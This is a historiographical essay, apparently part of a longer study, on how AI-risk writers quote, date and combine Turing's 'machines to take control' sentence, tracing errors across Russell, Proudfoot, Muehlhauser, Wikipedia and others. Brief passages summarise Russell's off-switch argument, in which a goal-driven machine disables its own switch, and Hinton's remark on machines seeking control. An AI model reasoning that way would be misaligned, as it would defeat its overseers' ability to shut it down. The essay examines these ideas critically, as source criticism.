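None of the twelve keeps the archivists' "c." before 1951, so none of their dates is strictly correct. A plain "1951" is defensible because it is the archivists' best estimate with the uncertainty removed. "Lecture" and "talk" are correct descriptions of the setting. "BBC broadcast", which follows Copeland, and "paper", Turing's own word, would be defensible, but none of the twelve uses either.

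The wording counts as correct if the writer quotes Turing's words accurately, even if only a few of them. Added commas and slips that don't change the meaning count as defensible. Rewording the sentence counts as wrong, and so does joining it to words from another text as if Turing had said them together.

| | Correct | Defensible | Wrong | Not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
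| Setting | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Wording | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 (paraphrase) |

Five texts have at least one entry in the "wrong" column: ScienceNorway's introduction, Prospect, APC, Wladawsky-Berger and Proudfoot. The first four are by people reporting on Russell. His own three quotations, in the book, the speech and the slide, have no entries there. That doesn't prove the reporters made the mistakes, since some of the mistakes could have come from something Russell said or wrote elsewhere.

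These numbers are too small to support a percentage. Even if the eight dated texts were a random sample of everything written about the sentence, one wrong date in eight would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 53% for the true error rate. The texts are not a random sample. Eight of the twelve are by Russell or about him, so the twelve are closer to five independent sources. A search for the phrase "machines to take control" also finds texts that kept the wording more easily than texts that changed it, so careless quotations are probably under-represented.

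A sample like this can show that a particular mistake exists, but not how common it is. Because the sample includes only one book, it can't support general claims about books on AI risk.

### Russell's *Human Compatible*

Russell gives the fullest and most careful quotation. It appears on page 134 of the publisher's proofs, early in the chapter "Overly Intelligent AI". The chapter opens with what he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now have only as much of a future as people allow them. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

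Russell then discusses earlier writers who had similar thoughts. The first is Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, who in 1847 complained about mechanical calculators and wondered whether better ones might plan to remedy their own defects. Russell thinks this may be the first speculation about existential risk from computing devices. He spends about a page on *Erewhon* and quotes the treatise's warning that human bondage will arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches".

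Russell quotes Turing's sentence immediately after presenting Butler's account of gradual dependence, so readers already know what "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*" refers to. None of the other eleven texts explains this. Russell does not say whether he thinks Turing meant to adopt Butler's account, but a few pages later he borrows a phrase from the treatise in *Erewhon* for machines that slowly reshape what people want.

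His date and setting closely match those in the archive. In the main text he describes a lecture given in Manchester in 1951, and in a note he adds that Turing gave it to the 51 Society and that the typescript is available online. He doesn't mention the BBC in connection with this lecture. He discusses the May 1951 talk separately on the next page, as a radio lecture on the Third Programme.

Russell's citation still has minor flaws. He starts the quotation at "It seems probable", with a capital letter, leaving out the "For" that ties this remark to the joke about intellectuals. He also omits the supposition that such machines are possible. He writes that Turing "repeated these concerns" in the radio talk of 15 May 1951, which implies that the Manchester lecture came first, but nobody knows the order.

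Russell is less careful in his notes than in the main text. In one note, he describes the Heretical Theory as "another lecture in which Turing predicted the subjugation of humankind". "Subjugation" is a harsher word than "control", and "another" implies that Turing also predicted this in the May talk, where he said only that machines might become cleverer than people. Russell also gets the title of that talk slightly wrong, as "Can digital machines think?" instead of "Can digital computers think?".

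In the rest of the chapter, Russell uses the May talk more than the control sentence, and he uses it rather freely. He quotes it with ellipses in place of Turing's statement that the danger would almost certainly come within a millennium "if it comes at all". Later he imagines machine intelligence growing astronomically in days or weeks and calls this, in Turing's words, "certainly something which can give us anxiety", though Turing was talking about a danger that he called remote.

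Russell also describes switching off the power as "the solution suggested by Alan Turing". This overstates Turing's remark, which he introduced with "Even if we could", but it gives Russell a proposal to argue against. He writes that a machine told to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off first. If it is intelligent enough to understand this, it has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

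This supplies the motive that the Heretical Theory lacks, and Russell seems well aware that he is adding it. He describes the reactions of Turing, Butler's Erewhonians and the novelist Frank Herbert as reflecting "inchoate fears", and says that if unease were all people had to go on, the only plausible response would be to curtail AI research. He dislikes that idea, so he looks for the actual reason why better AI might be bad. On his account, Turing's sentence is an early sign of the worry and does not justify it.

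### Russell's speech, slide and abstract

In his much shorter Oslo speech, Russell largely does not distinguish Turing's argument from his own. He asks how people can "retain power, forever" over entities far more powerful than themselves, and says that Turing's answer in 1951 was that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

The quoted words are accurate, but Turing was not asking how to keep power over machines when he wrote them.

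Russell then adds, "Hurt, in other words, and lots of it." The word refers back to Francis Bacon's remark, which Russell had quoted earlier, that the mechanical arts can serve for hurt as well as for remedy. The judgement is Russell's, since Turing didn't say that machine control would hurt anybody. Russell next says that "the argument is simple enough" and explains that people will lose if an AI system's objectives conflict with theirs. A guest at the banquet could easily have thought that this was Turing's argument, but Turing's own reasons had nothing to do with conflicting objectives.

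On the slide he made with Song, Russell quotes the sentence about feeble powers and the clause about machines taking control, with an ellipsis replacing Turing's remark that machines would not die and could converse with each other. Muehlhauser and Wladawsky-Berger make the same cut. It is a natural cut because it makes the quotation short enough to read at a glance and keeps Turing's claim that machines would outstrip people. But it leaves that claim as the only reason given for Turing's "therefore".

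The abstract of the Chicago lecture departs furthest from what Turing said. According to the University of Pittsburgh's page, he "predicted that AGI would result in the machines taking control". Nobody used the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) in Turing's day, but it is a fair enough label for the machine he described. The next claim, that Turing believed "doom is inevitable", is harder to defend. The lecture was to endorse his concern but reject this belief.

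Turing didn't mention doom, and he called a key step in his argument only probable. Russell may not have written the abstract, and nothing in *Human Compatible* is as strong as the abstract.

### How others report it

ScienceNorway's introduction misquotes Turing as concluding that "We should expect that machines will take control." Russell quotes the actual words several paragraphs later. The misquotation is easier to read, but it changes the meaning. Without "have to", the expectation no longer sounds forced on us by an argument, and "will" makes the event sound certain.

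The APC columnist also drops "have to", writing that Turing predicted that "at some stage, … we should expect the machines to take control". The ellipsis replaces only "therefore". Nothing marks the missing "have to", so a reader who notices the ellipsis will reasonably assume the rest is exact. However, the columnist introduces the quotation as a prediction, which makes it hard to mistake "should" for advice.

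Wladawsky-Berger words the main clause correctly, but only he writes that Turing said it "while answering a question during a lecture in 1951". The sentence is the last one of a prepared text, the Heretical Theory, so Turing did not come up with it in answer to a question. He may well have taken questions after reading the paper, and he could have repeated the sentence then. The mistake matters a little for the dispute about how serious Turing was, because an improvised answer is easier to dismiss as a joke than a written conclusion.

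The Prospect article has the only wrong date, and it is the most instructive of the twelve. The reviewer first describes the *Mind* paper of 1950, in which Turing argued that a thinking machine was feasible. Then come three quotations, run together as a single train of thought:

1. Machine thinking would soon outstrip our feeble powers. This is from the Heretical Theory, and the reviewer writes that Turing said it "at the time", meaning the time of the *Mind* paper.
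2. A thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" This is from the May 1951 talk.
3. At some stage, Turing "concluded", we should have to expect the machines to take control. This is from the Heretical Theory again.

The article quotes Turing's own words, but in an order he never used. In the May talk, he asks where we should be and then considers keeping the machines subservient. The article omits that answer and follows the question directly with the machines taking control.

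Most readers will take the reviewer's "At the time" to mean that the words come from the paper just mentioned, and will not find them there. The reviewer also says that Turing cited Butler's *Erewhon*, which is true of both works, so seeing the novel in the paper's bibliography could persuade readers that they have the right text. "At the time" is a loose phrase, though, and the reviewer is hardly wrong if it means the early 1950s in general, as it might for somebody writing seventy years later.

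The reviewer is more careful than most about whether Turing was afraid, commenting after the quotations that this was not a new fear, "if indeed fear it was". Of the other writers, only Proudfoot raises any doubt about this.

### Proudfoot's millennium

The other joined quotation comes from Proudfoot, who wrote her article to reassure people. She complains that modern pundits exaggerate AI's progress, and contrasts them with Turing, who thought the prospect of such machines "remote" but "not astronomically remote". She quotes his remark that "if it comes at all it will almost certainly be within the next millennium", then continues: "And then, he said, 'we should have to expect the machines to take control.'"

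She quotes the May talk up to "And then", and the rest is from the Heretical Theory. "And then" replaces Turing's "At some stage therefore". Turing left open how long machines might be cleverer than people before taking control. In her version, the machines take control as soon as they arrive, and the whole sequence probably happens within a thousand years.

Joining the two texts doesn't always make Turing more alarming. The Prospect reviewer leaves out the millennium, so machine control could seem fairly close, but Proudfoot attaches the millennium to the control sentence, so control seems far away.

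### A timeline and a campaign page

Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, when he compiled his timeline. He had evidently read more of the Heretical Theory than its last lines, since he explains that Turing described ways in which intelligent computers might learn and improve, useful context that most of the others leave out. He also puts an ellipsis at each end of his quotation to show that Turing's sentences begin before it and continue after it. He misquotes one word, writing "has started" for "had started".

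His heading for the entry, "Potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover", is more doubtful. Turing suggests that machines that think would quickly come to think better than people, but he says only that they would take control "at some stage". He didn't forecast a fast takeover, though what he wrote is compatible with one, and the word "potentially" softens the heading.

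PauseAI's page gives no date, title or occasion for the quotation, only Turing's name, his portrait and a description of him as the father of computer science and AI. It keeps the part about the machines conversing but replaces the part about them not dying with an ellipsis. It also omits the clause about Butler and puts a full stop after "control", which makes the sentence look complete.

The next quotation on the page is from Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton points out that getting more control helps with almost any goal, and says that nobody knows how to stop machines from ever wanting it. Together, the two quotations make a better argument than Turing's does alone because, much as in *Human Compatible*, a later writer supplies the machines' motive for taking control.

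### When authors start from somebody else

Some writers on AI risk begin their histories with something other than Turing's sentence. Toby Ord opens his Nautilus article *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020) at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, when a small group of scientists met to plan research on intelligent machines. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a chapter on the history of AI existential safety, quotes the *Mind* paper in its passage on early ideas and describes most thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative.

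The main rival to Turing's sentence is probably a 1965 passage by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with him at Bletchley Park. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, so the first machine of this kind would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Russell calls this passage a staple of discussions about superintelligent AI and says people usually leave out the caveats at the end.

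The Prospect reviewer ends Good's sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make", leaving out his condition. A Roanoke College course page that lists quotations from Barrat's *Our Final Invention* does the same. But the page also includes Barrat's own restatement of the condition, that keeping such a machine under control "isn't a given" and that the machine will have to tell us how.

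## How the differences arose

Most of these mistakes could happen without anyone misunderstanding Turing. Writers shortened a date to fit a reference list, combined two talks to save space, or trusted an earlier author who had miscounted. Scholars who know Turing's papers well have made the same kinds of mistake about other details. Their cases are useful because readers can check who was right against a dated script or a printed page.

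### How "c. 1951" became "1951"

Copeland keeps the archivists' "c." in the standard edition, *The Essential Turing*. He prints "(c.1951)" after the title of the Heretical Theory in the table of contents and at the head of the chapter, but gives the May 1951 talk a plain "1951". A writer who looked in either place would have seen that the year given for the Heretical Theory was an estimate.

The author-date style labels a work with a surname and a year, which leaves little room to mark the year as an estimate. Muehlhauser's timeline therefore lists the *Mind* paper as "Turing (1950)" and the Heretical Theory as "Turing (1951)". The two dates look equally certain, although the first comes from a dated journal issue and the second from an archivist's judgement. Anyone who writes "in 1951" from such a list cannot tell that the year should have a "c." before it.

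Copeland himself dropped a qualifier in the same book. In one footnote he dates Turing's handbook for programmers of the Manchester computer "n.d., c. 1950", meaning that it has no date and that 1950 is an estimate. In another footnote, more than a hundred pages later, he gives the date as 1950. He had probably learned nothing new about it in between. The later footnote only gives the source of a quotation, and the year there mainly helps identify the handbook.

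The missing "c." causes the most trouble when a writer relies on the exact year. Russell wrote that Turing "repeated" his concerns in the May talk, which is true only if the Heretical Theory came first. Both places where he could have read the text put it first. At King's College the Heretical Theory has the reference AMT/B/4, the May talk AMT/B/5 and the January 1952 discussion AMT/B/6. Copeland prints them in the same order, and also lists them that way when he describes Turing's "three radio broadcasts" on AI. A reader could easily take the order of the folders or chapters for the order of events, though there is no direct evidence that Russell did.

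### Two texts called "Intelligent Machinery"

The 1996 printing of Turing's text has its full title on the first page, but the heading at the top of the next page is only "Intelligent Machinery", the exact title of his 1948 report. Someone who had a photocopy of only the inside pages and looked up that title in a list of Turing's works would find the 1948 report instead.

Someone who read the report might not notice the mix-up, because the report also contains a reply to the objection from Gödel's theorem, a machine that learns from pleasure and pain, and a random element. Only someone looking for the sentence about machines taking control would notice that it was missing.

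The shortened heading is a documented source of confusion, but none of the eight texts that date the sentence puts it in 1948. The only wrong date among them, Prospect's 1950, came from the *Mind* paper.

### When an edition supplies the year

The known printings of the Heretical Theory date from 1959, 1996, 1999 and 2004. Turing died in 1954, so a reader who sees "Turing (2004)" will realise that 2004 is the date of an edition. The greater danger is that a writer who notices the problem will replace 2004 with a more plausible but wrong year, such as 1948 or 1950.

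An edition's year is easier to mistake for the real date when the two are close. Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers appeared in a journal volume labelled 1936–7. Copeland points out that people sometimes misdate the paper to 1937, and that its two parts came out on 30 November and 23 December 1936. Jones gave the correct year in his 2004 article on the BBC talks, but 1937 in his 2016 article.

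Turing's design for the National Physical Laboratory's computer has a similar problem. His assistant Michael Woodger remembered a laboratory file that dated the finished report to 1945, though the laboratory destroyed the file in 1952. Turing submitted the report to the laboratory's executive committee in February 1946, and an edition published forty years later is titled *A. M. Turing's ACE Report of 1946*. A reader who knows only the edition will probably mistake 1946 for the year of writing.

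Sources also disagree on the date of Copeland's edition of the Heretical Theory, in *Machine Intelligence 15*. Copeland and Jones both date the volume to 1999, but dblp lists it as 1995. The earlier year may be the date of a meeting rather than of the book, a common mix-up with conference volumes, but this is a guess.

An edition can also mislead readers about what kind of text they are reading. The May 2023 version of Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* describes the Heretical Theory as an "article" that Turing wrote in 1951. He never published it, but it has a title and appeared in a journal in 1996, so it looks like an article in any reference list, which is enough to explain the mistake.

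### How two talks became one

Proudfoot knew that the May talk and the Heretical Theory were different texts when she joined them in her IEEE Spectrum article. A paragraph earlier, she quotes "then where should we be?" from what she calls Turing's first BBC radio talk, and "our feeble powers" from "another talk". She then moves from the "next millennium" of the May talk to the control sentence with the words "And then, he said". She is therefore more likely to have joined the texts to save space in a short magazine article than to have misread them.

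In the same article, Proudfoot also joins material from 1949 and 1951. Turing told *The Times* in June 1949 that machines would eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms, and Proudfoot describes the alarmed response in the press. She continues, "But Turing said drily", and quotes his comparison with the pig and the rat. That remark comes from the May 1951 talk, nearly two years later, but in her version he seems to be answering the newspapers directly.

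The layout of *The Essential Turing* makes it easy to join the Heretical Theory to the May talk. The control sentence is at the bottom of page 475, and the chapter on the May talk starts on page 476. In his introduction to the Heretical Theory, Copeland also encourages readers to treat the two as a single vision of the future by mentioning machines taking control and adding that there is "more of the same" in the next chapter.

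A joined quotation is hard to correct because every word in it is genuine. Anyone who checks either "within the next millennium" or "we should have to expect the machines to take control" will find it, so the mistake shows up only when somebody looks for both in the same text. By December 2022 Alan D. Thompson, a writer on AI, had reposted Proudfoot's article on his website with a note that it was older than the language model GPT-3, but he did not correct the joined quotation.

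### A miscount that Copeland probably inherited

In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, Sara Turing calls her son's May 1951 talk the second in its series, but Jones's list, drawn from the BBC's transcripts, puts it third.

She probably miscounted because she had forgotten Hartree, who spoke first. The titles may have contributed, since Hartree's and Newman's talks were both called "Automatic Calculating Machines", like the series itself. Someone reading a list of titles could have mistaken the talks of 5 and 8 May for one talk and its repeat.

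Copeland also calls Turing's talk the second, but he must have reached that number differently, because he includes Hartree among the speakers. He took the names from a letter that Wilkes sent him in 1997. In the script, which Copeland prints a few pages later, Turing says that Hartree has put "a different point of view", so Hartree had already spoken. Turing's talk could therefore have been the second only if Newman's came later.

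The most likely explanation is that Copeland took "second" from Sara Turing and the names from Wilkes, and didn't notice that the two sources conflicted. He has no footnote for the number, but just before it he cites her biography for details of the talk's repeat. The wrong number could also have come from Wilkes, who was writing 46 years after the series. Jones's article could not easily have helped Copeland, because it came out in the same year as *The Essential Turing*.

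The miscount does not change the meaning of the control sentence, but it shows how a mistake can come to seem reliable. A reader who finds "second" in both books might think that Turing's mother and a scholar arrived at it independently, when both books may rely on one source.

### Slips by careful people

Some errors have no source. Turing knew *Erewhon* well but dated it to 1865 in the *Mind* paper, seven years too early. In the standard edition, Copeland corrects other mistakes in the paper, such as cross-references to the wrong pages, but reprints this date without comment.

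Copeland also misquotes the *Mind* paper in his introduction to the Heretical Theory. Turing describes looking for a number with a certain property by trying 51, then 52, and continuing "until we got a number that worked". Copeland's printing of the paper has "and go on" before these words, but his introduction, which starts two pages later, has "and so on". "And so on" is so common that a person copying the passage could easily write it without noticing.

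Jones gives the first page of the *Mind* paper as 443 instead of 433. In three notes, he also lists Donald Michie, one of the editors of *Machine Intelligence 15*, as "S. Michie". He may have taken the initial from the next editor, S. Muggleton, and he probably repeated the mistake by copying his own note.

None of these slips changes the argument of the book it appears in, but they show that even a good book can get a word wrong when quoting an accurate source.

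### How to tell copying from coincidence

When two authors make the same mistake, one may have copied the other, both may have copied somebody else, or each may have made it independently. A mistake is weaker evidence of copying if it is easy to make. Many people will turn "c. 1951" into "1951" on their own, so that error is weaker evidence than "S. Michie", which few would write independently.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose one author has made a mistake, and a second author would certainly repeat it if they copied from the first. Before comparing the two texts, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the second author copied, or odds of 1 to 4.

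- **A natural mistake:** if nine in ten authors would make it anyway, finding it in both texts multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. The chance of copying rises from 20% to about 22%.
- **An odd mistake:** if only one in a hundred would make it, the odds go up by a factor of 100, to 25 to 1. The chance of copying is then about 96%.

Writers sometimes correct mistakes when they copy a quotation, so the absence of a source's mistake doesn't prove that a writer didn't copy from that source. But if the quotation includes words of Turing's that the supposed source leaves out, the writer must have found those words elsewhere.

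Leftovers from an earlier copy are even better evidence than mistakes. Turing's paper, as printed in *Mind* in 1950, contains cross-references to pages 21, 24 and 25. The article runs from page 433 to page 460, so nobody would have invented those numbers for the printed version. Copeland concludes that they are page numbers from Turing's typescript, which no longer survives.

In a 2004 article, Jones wrote that "roughly a year" had passed between the *Mind* paper and the May 1951 talk. His 2016 article has "almost a year" in a nearly identical sentence. The actual gap was about seven months. Two authors with the dates in front of them would be unlikely to make that mistake independently, and the similar wording here leaves little doubt that Jones reused his earlier text.

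The table lists some oddities that could help to trace later quotations or references.

| Oddity in a later text | Where the author may have found it |
|---|---|
| *Erewhon* dated 1865 | The bibliography of Turing's *Mind* paper |
| "Once the machine thinking method has started" | Muehlhauser's timeline |
| "And then" before "we should have to expect" | Proudfoot's article |
| "Can digital machines think?" as the title of the May talk | Russell's notes |
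| "S. Michie" as an editor of *Machine Intelligence 15* | Jones's 2004 article |

Some of the differences are better evidence of copying than others. Two people could easily change the verb to "has started" independently, since that is the more usual tense in modern English, but it would be a strange coincidence if both independently wrote "S. Michie".

### What the test shows about AI risk texts

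Seven of the twelve texts give the date as plain "1951", which is a natural way to shorten the archivists' date. Wikipedia's editors and Muehlhauser could each have taken it from the same reference, so the shared date is no evidence that any of the texts copied another.

ScienceNorway's introduction and the APC column both omit "have to", and both concern Russell. He might have shortened the sentence that way when speaking, and two listeners might have written down what they heard. But their wordings differ in other respects, and the change is easy to make. The history of AI risk on LessWrong's wiki uses a similar phrase for a different prediction, that "we should expect machines" to hold conversations like humans, so a writer can evidently arrive at "we should expect" without taking it from Russell.

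Wladawsky-Berger was writing about Russell's ideas, which probably explains why his quotation has the same cut as Russell and Song's slide, from "feeble powers" to machines taking control. Muehlhauser published his timeline in 2012, seven years before *Human Compatible*, and could easily have made the same cut independently.

Russell's note cites the typescript in the online archive, and nothing in his quotation gives a reason to doubt that he used it. He did not take the quotation from Muehlhauser's timeline alone, because it leaves out the remark about dying and the reference to Butler, both of which Russell includes. Wikipedia's version of May 2023 would not have been enough either, because it omits the claim that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", with which Russell begins.

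Wikipedia's quotation includes "for the sake of argument" and the reference to *Erewhon*, neither of which is in Muehlhauser's timeline. Wikipedia's editors could have learned about the Heretical Theory from Muehlhauser, but they must have taken at least some of the words from a fuller text.

Wikipedia and the University of Pittsburgh's abstract both apply the later term "artificial general intelligence" to Turing's prediction. This is weak evidence of copying, because people who write about AI risk use the term constantly and could easily apply it to Turing's machines independently.

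### Chains that can be followed

The LessWrong wiki's history of AI risk describes itself as a summary of the series that includes Muehlhauser's timeline. Muehlhauser left the *Mind* paper out of the timeline because he considered it to be only about the possibility of AI, and he listed the Heretical Theory under 1951. But the wiki's sentence on Turing is about 1950 and machines that converse indistinguishably from humans, which fits the *Mind* paper. A reader who relied on that sentence would therefore get the better-known text instead of the Heretical Theory. Whoever wrote the summary may have drawn on another post in the series or simply written down what most people know about Turing.

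The timeline's reference list gives the title of the Heretical Theory and the year 1951 but no edition or page numbers, so it does not show which text the timeline used. In a comment below the timeline, Muehlhauser said that he relied heavily on research and editing assistants, and that they spent most of the hours that went into the post. An assistant could have introduced "has started", or the mistake could have come from whatever text they were using.

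A longer chain leads to Fermat's Library, the website that hosts an annotated copy of the Heretical Theory. A stamp on that copy shows that somebody downloaded it from the publisher's website at the state and university library in Bremen on 20 June 2012, three days before the centenary of Turing's birth. The copy is of the 1996 printing, so if that printing followed Sara Turing's biography, the whole chain is:

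1. A typed copy of the Heretical Theory, now hard to identify.
2. Sara Turing's biography, 1959.
3. *Philosophia Mathematica*, 1996.
4. The download in Bremen, 2012.
5. Fermat's Library, with its added notes.

The stamp and the journal's page headings establish the last three links. The website's annotators must have got the date and the BBC broadcast from somewhere other than the journal, most likely Copeland's edition, either directly or through another website.

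ScienceNorway's introduction to Russell's speech misquotes Turing, but Russell quotes him correctly in the speech itself. The error probably arose when somebody at the website summarised the speech.

Wikipedia may offer the best chance of tracing a longer chain, because it keeps dated earlier versions of its articles. The first version to include the Heretical Theory would show when "In 1951" and "article" entered, and which source the editor cited. If a book on AI risk came out later and made the same unusual cut, from "the consequences of constructing them" straight to the machines not dying, its author might well have started from Wikipedia. If the book came first, the editor could have copied it. A version from 2023 cannot show which came first, because most of the well-known books on the subject were already in print by then.
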